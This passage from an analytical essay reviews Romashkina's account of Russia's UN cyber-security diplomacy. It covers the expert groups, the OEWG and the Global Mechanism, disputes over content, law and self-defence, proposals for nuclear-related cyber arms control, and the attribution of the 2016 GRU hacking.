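The General Assembly adopted a much weaker text that December. Romashkina compared the texts and found that it left out military uses of information technology, definitions of "information weapons" and "information warfare", and any mention of a ban. It also left out a passage comparing the effects of such weapons with those of other arms, which she thinks could have let negotiators borrow from the regimes that control weapons of mass destruction. The resolution supports her account, since the Assembly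 asked governments only whether "international principles" would be advisable. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, as Vershinin recalled 25 years later in *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Vershinin at side-event*, but Russia had given up the ban to get that consensus.

Russia reintroduced the resolution every year, and until 2004 it passed without a vote. From 2005 to 2008, only the United States voted against it each year, while 176 to 179 states voted in favour. Romashkina attributes this to disputes over concepts and over whether to recognise military uses of ICT. The United States stopped voting against the resolution in 2009, after Barack Obama became president.

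Meanwhile, small groups of governmental experts (GGEs) tried to agree on the substance.

| Group | Member states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | 15 | No agreed report on the substance |
| 2009–2010 | 15 | Report mentioning states' use of ICT for warfare and intelligence |
| 2012–2013 | 15 | Report applying existing international law to ICT |
| 2014–2015 | 20 | Report with voluntary norms |
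| 2016–2017 | 25 | No agreed report |
| 2019–2021 | 25 | Report developing the earlier norms |

According to Romashkina, the first group failed over two questions. Russia, China, Brazil and others wanted to discuss military threats, while the United States, Britain, Germany and France would discuss only crime and terrorism. Russia also wanted to cover the content of information, which the United States refused. The 2010 report was therefore a gain for Russia on the military question.

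She overstates what Russia won in 2015. She writes that the main outcome was paragraph 12 of the experts' report, "on the adoption of" the Rules of Conduct, her name for a code that Russia, China and four Central Asian states had circulated that January. But the experts only took note of the code in that paragraph. They listed eleven norms of their own in paragraph 13 and called them "voluntary, non-binding". The code would have forbidden states to use ICT to undermine one another's political, economic and social stability, and none of the eleven norms goes that far.

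### Breakdown, rivalry and a permanent forum

The fifth group collapsed in June 2017. Romashkina thinks the main cause was a dispute between Russia and the United States over armed self-defence against cyberattacks. She also says that accusations of Russian interference in the American election prevented a meeting that year at which the two presidents could have endorsed the rules. But Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin did meet, in Hamburg in July 2017. Trump announced that they had discussed a joint cyber security unit, then dropped the idea within a day.

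In 2018 the Assembly set up two rival bodies. The United States proposed one, a new GGE, and Russia proposed the other, an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) open to all member states. Romashkina's table gives the vote on the Russian resolution as 119 to 45, with 14 abstentions, but she names only 41 of the 45 opponents. The table lists no abstentions for 2016, although she writes in the same chapter that Ukraine abstained.

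Her figures for 2019 are 129 in favour, 6 against and 45 abstentions. Far fewer states voted no than before, but the number that voted no or abstained fell only from 59 to 51. Most of the former opponents probably abstained, which is far short of supporting a Russian treaty.

Both groups reached consensus in 2021, and Russia and the United States sponsored a joint resolution. Romashkina describes this as a merger, which is a little misleading. The UN had already created a second OEWG to follow the first, under a resolution that PIR Center's *Hacking the Future* also cites. States kept the OEWG and did not convene another GGE. PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) calls the thaw between mid-2021 and early 2022 "an aberration".

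The OEWG still continued after the thaw ended. It finished its work in July 2025, when states agreed to replace it with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the new body as open to all and led by states. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, delegates organised its work in March 2026 and held the first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July. They discussed threats, voluntary norms, international law, confidence-building and help for states with fewer resources. One topic was a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident.

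Romashkina noted in 2023 that the crisis over Ukraine had not stopped the UN talks, and they have continued since. But a permanent forum for discussing voluntary norms falls short of the binding regime she wants.

### Three disputes that remain

The oldest dispute is over whether the rules should cover content. Russia and its partners argue that a campaign of messages can destabilise a country as surely as malware can. In *Формирование международного режима в области информационной безопасности* ("Forming an international regime in information security"), Shitkov, Polyakova and Smirnov (2025) argue that the United States resists such rules because it has the world's most effective propaganda system, from Hollywood to social networks, and wants no limits on it.

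Western critics suspect Russia of wanting international approval for censorship. PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, argues that Moscow uses diplomacy at the UN to undermine the open internet while spreading propaganda and disinformation online. *The Dangers of a New Russian Proposal for a UN Convention*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, favours a rival plan with "a freer vision of internet governance".

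The critics have a good case, given the wording of the 2015 code. If a foreign broadcaster showed that a minister secretly owned a villa, the minister's government could say that the report undermined political stability. The code recognises that people have the same rights online as offline, but it allows restrictions under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and each government would be the first to decide whether its own restrictions were justified. Romashkina's nuclear agenda does not need limits on what broadcasters report, because states could agree to keep malware out of early warning systems without them.

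The second dispute is over law. Romashkina reports that the United States considers existing law sufficient and wants states to gain practical experience with incidents before they write more law. Russia wants a treaty, and in July 2023 it gave the OEWG another outline of a new instrument. Lumiste explains in *There and back again* that Russia accepts that the UN Charter applies to cyberspace but says states cannot "just" apply specialised bodies of law such as international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

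Romashkina shares the Russian worry that rules for cyber conflict would legitimise it. She praises the 2015 report for seeking to prevent such conflict, and says the Americans wanted to "legalize and regulate" it. But the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners and the wounded without approving of war. The 2021 GGE report likewise says that recalling humanitarian principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict".

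Her case for binding rules is stronger where existing law is vague, but it is hard to tell how vague the law is. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, fewer than a fifth of the UN's members. Russia's alternative, a convention, also has few sponsors. Romashkina says about 100 countries have come to co-sponsor Russia's resolutions, but the Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the United Nations lists only six sponsors of the convention concept: Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela.

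According to *New Tallinn Paper on Russia's Cyber Policy Efforts in the United Nations*, published by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE), Russia has worked towards a new legal regime in small steps over many years. Romashkina similarly describes the 2021 GGE report as the start of a process that would turn the norms into "soft" law, meaning rules that carry political weight but that no court can enforce.

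The third dispute, over self-defence, matters most for war and peace. The UN Charter lets a state defend itself against an armed attack. In a 2011 submission to the UN, the United States said that disruptive activities in cyberspace could sometimes amount to an armed attack. Hackers who opened a dam, for example, could drown a town just as bombing the dam would. Cuba disagrees, saying that a cyberattack never amounts to an armed attack. Russia objects to states identifying the attacker without evidence.

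Romashkina illustrates the danger with Israel's May 2019 air strike on a building in Gaza that, according to Israel, housed Hamas hackers. She says Israel used force "not even in response" but to prevent a cyberattack. But in the headline of the article she cites, Israel "responds", and the Israeli military said it had already stopped the cyberattack before it struck the building. The two sides were also exchanging rocket fire and air strikes at the time, so the episode is a poor guide to what a state would do in peacetime.

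Russian diplomats resist language on armed self-defence against cyberattacks, yet Russian experts widely read the country's nuclear doctrine as allowing even a nuclear response to some such attacks. Romashkina does not try to resolve this tension.

### Her proposals

Romashkina set out her own two-part programme in her 2019 article for the Russian International Affairs Council. In the first part, Russia, the United States and China would agree on what strategic stability means, how dangerous ICT threats are, how to estimate the probability of deliberate and accidental attacks, and how a state would probably respond to an attack on its nuclear forces. In the second, which would run alongside the first, states would start work on an arms control regime with a ban on attacking certain targets, limits on offensive tools or a commitment to give them up, and a convention against harmful uses of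 ICT in the nuclear sphere. The unsigned conclusion of the 2023 book repeats most of the second part.

Agreed definitions are the easiest item, because they require no inspections. One suggestion in the conclusion is to add ICT threats to a glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to refine in 2016. Joint estimates of how likely an attack is to succeed would be much harder, because each government would have to describe the weak points in its own systems, which it would be unlikely to do in front of its rivals. The three powers could still usefully tell one another which kinds of intrusion they would mistake for preparations for a first strike.

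The conclusion of the 2023 book proposes that governments agree on lists of critical nuclear infrastructure and treat any attempt to affect it through ICT as an attempted disarming strike, "with appropriate consequences". Romashkina hopes this agreed response would become part of a policy of deterrence like the one that governed nuclear weapons in the Cold War. But it would be risky, because investigators may need weeks to trace malware, whereas early warning systems show within minutes roughly where a missile came from. Investigators who are 90 per cent sure of the culprit will be wrong one time in ten. A government might expel diplomats on those odds, but it should not retaliate as if for a disarming strike. A safer agreement would commit the victim to consult the suspected attacker before retaliating.

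Whether the ban on targets could work depends on how wide it is. Romashkina wants it to cover "primarily military facilities", which the law of war normally allows armed forces to attack. Under her rule, an air force could lawfully bomb an enemy radar during a war but could not switch it off with a computer, though that might kill nobody. Few armed forces would accept this. A ban limited to nuclear command and early warning makes more sense because both sides lose if those systems fail in a crisis. Even then, some satellites and communication lines serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so negotiators would have to decide which ones to protect.

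Spying would be a problem for her nuclear convention, because the same tools serve for espionage and attack. If the convention banned only "harmful" use, an intruder could always claim to be gathering information. A ban on all intrusion would be clearer, but intelligence agencies would have to give up a source they value, and they could cheat, hoping nobody would notice. The victim might be the only one to know of a violation, and might keep quiet to avoid revealing how it had found the intruder.

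Limits on offensive cyber tools would be almost impossible to verify. An inspector can examine a missile without disabling it, but a cyber weapon often depends on a flaw that the target has not discovered, so showing the weapon to a rival would let the rival fix the flaw. Defenders also use many of the same tools to test their own networks. Romashkina lists control of dual-use ICT among the questions that need serious diplomatic effort, but she proposes no way to inspect it.

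In the 2023 book, Stefanovich proposes a more modest alternative, in which the five recognised nuclear powers would state that they understand the consequences of interfering with nuclear command and will try to avoid anything that might look like it. They could also discuss how to attribute attacks and analyse malware. A declaration would not stop a determined attacker, but no treaty on cyber weapons could guarantee that either. The declaration would also leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

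### Attribution and the accusations against Russia

Any of these rules would need a way to establish who broke them. Romashkina argued in a 2023 article on controlling cyber weapons that a war could start by mistake because states have no universal method for identifying attackers, no criteria for deciding when a cyberattack counts as an armed attack, and no shared principles for investigating incidents. The Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation makes the same three points in nearly the same words.

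In section 4.3 of the book by Romashkina and colleagues, Markov discusses the attribution of cyberattacks in more detail and, in places, more hopefully. Investigators compare the malware, the network that delivered it, the servers that controlled it, traces left by the programmers, intelligence reports and possible motives. Attackers can plant false clues, but Markov notes that these often backfire because attackers do not control every trace they leave. He rates the reliability of technical attribution as high and that of legal attribution, which assigns responsibility to a state, as low. He expects engineers to overcome many of the technical barriers, but he considers politics decisive in international relations because an accused state can deny the attack, deny any link with the hackers or say that it could not have stopped them.

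He also complains, fairly, that most accusations come from American organisations, which by his count publish 90 per cent of attribution reports. These mostly name China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. If a treaty relied on such reports, Moscow would think its opponents were judging it. Romashkina suggests international monitoring of dangerous incidents, which could help if the monitors came from several blocs, though they would still depend on governments for secret evidence.

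Romashkina treats the accusations against Russia mainly as an obstacle to talks and says little about whether they are true. The best-known case deserves more attention. In July 2018 American prosecutors charged 12 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, with hacking the Democratic Party and the Clinton campaign in 2016. The prosecutors named the officers and their units, described the malware, and traced bitcoin payments for servers and a website. They also described searches on a Moscow server for English phrases that appeared hours later in the first post by "Guccifer 2.0", who claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker.

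Moscow denies involvement. Markov cites the president's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, and the then secretary of the Security Council, Nikolai Patrushev, on the lack of evidence for such charges. The demand for evidence has some basis, since under the 2015 GGE report, states should substantiate such accusations. The prosecutors published their findings without all the underlying intelligence, and no court has tested them because the accused remain out of reach. Markov also cites Putin's complaint that American authorities did not answer 80 Russian inquiries about computer attacks.

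Still, an indictment with names, dates and payments is far more than a bare assertion. Markov writes that accusations over American elections ended with officials admitting they lacked evidence. In the 2021 statement he cites, American officials said they had no evidence that a foreign government had changed votes or disrupted the count in the 2020 election, but they did not withdraw the charge that Russians had hacked political organisations.

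Romashkina and Markov also apply a less strict standard when the suspects are American. She writes that states were "very likely" behind the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, and he repeats the view that American and Israeli groups were behind the Stuxnet malware. Both judgments are reasonable, although neither government has formally accepted responsibility. By that standard, Russia was very likely responsible for the 2016 hacking too.

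### Can shared danger produce agreement?

The bluntest doubts about her programme are in Arbatov's foreword to her own book. He writes that it is "hardly realistic" to expect specific agreements limiting the use of ICT against other states in the foreseeable future. He says propaganda aims affect states' initiatives, and he does not exempt Russia. He considers the report that all 193 UN members approved in March 2021, which a Russian representative called a triumph, "very far from their tacit practical activities". He also sees no way at present to extend arms control to cyber weapons.

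Romashkina again appeals to mutual vulnerability, which she thinks should lead the great powers to draw "red lines" in cyberspace, in law as well as in practice. According to the unsigned introduction, crises have often pushed states towards agreement. Yet she concedes in chapter 1 that states lack clear incentives to comply with norms and see no concrete benefit in doing so. Mutual vulnerability does not remove that problem, because a state that fears attack has reason to want rules for others but also to keep its own weapons in case the rules fail.

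Cold War history gives the argument about crises some support. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The link needed no verification, and each government could detect most forbidden tests from a distance, so neither step required inspectors on the other side's territory. A promise to call before retaliating for a suspected cyberattack would resemble the link, but a limit on offensive software would need verification that could not be done from a distance.

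Arbatov wants diplomats and experts to keep talking about ICT, but he puts the older treaties first. He argues that the nuclear powers will have no basis for working together on weapons that can't be counted if they abandon control over those that can.
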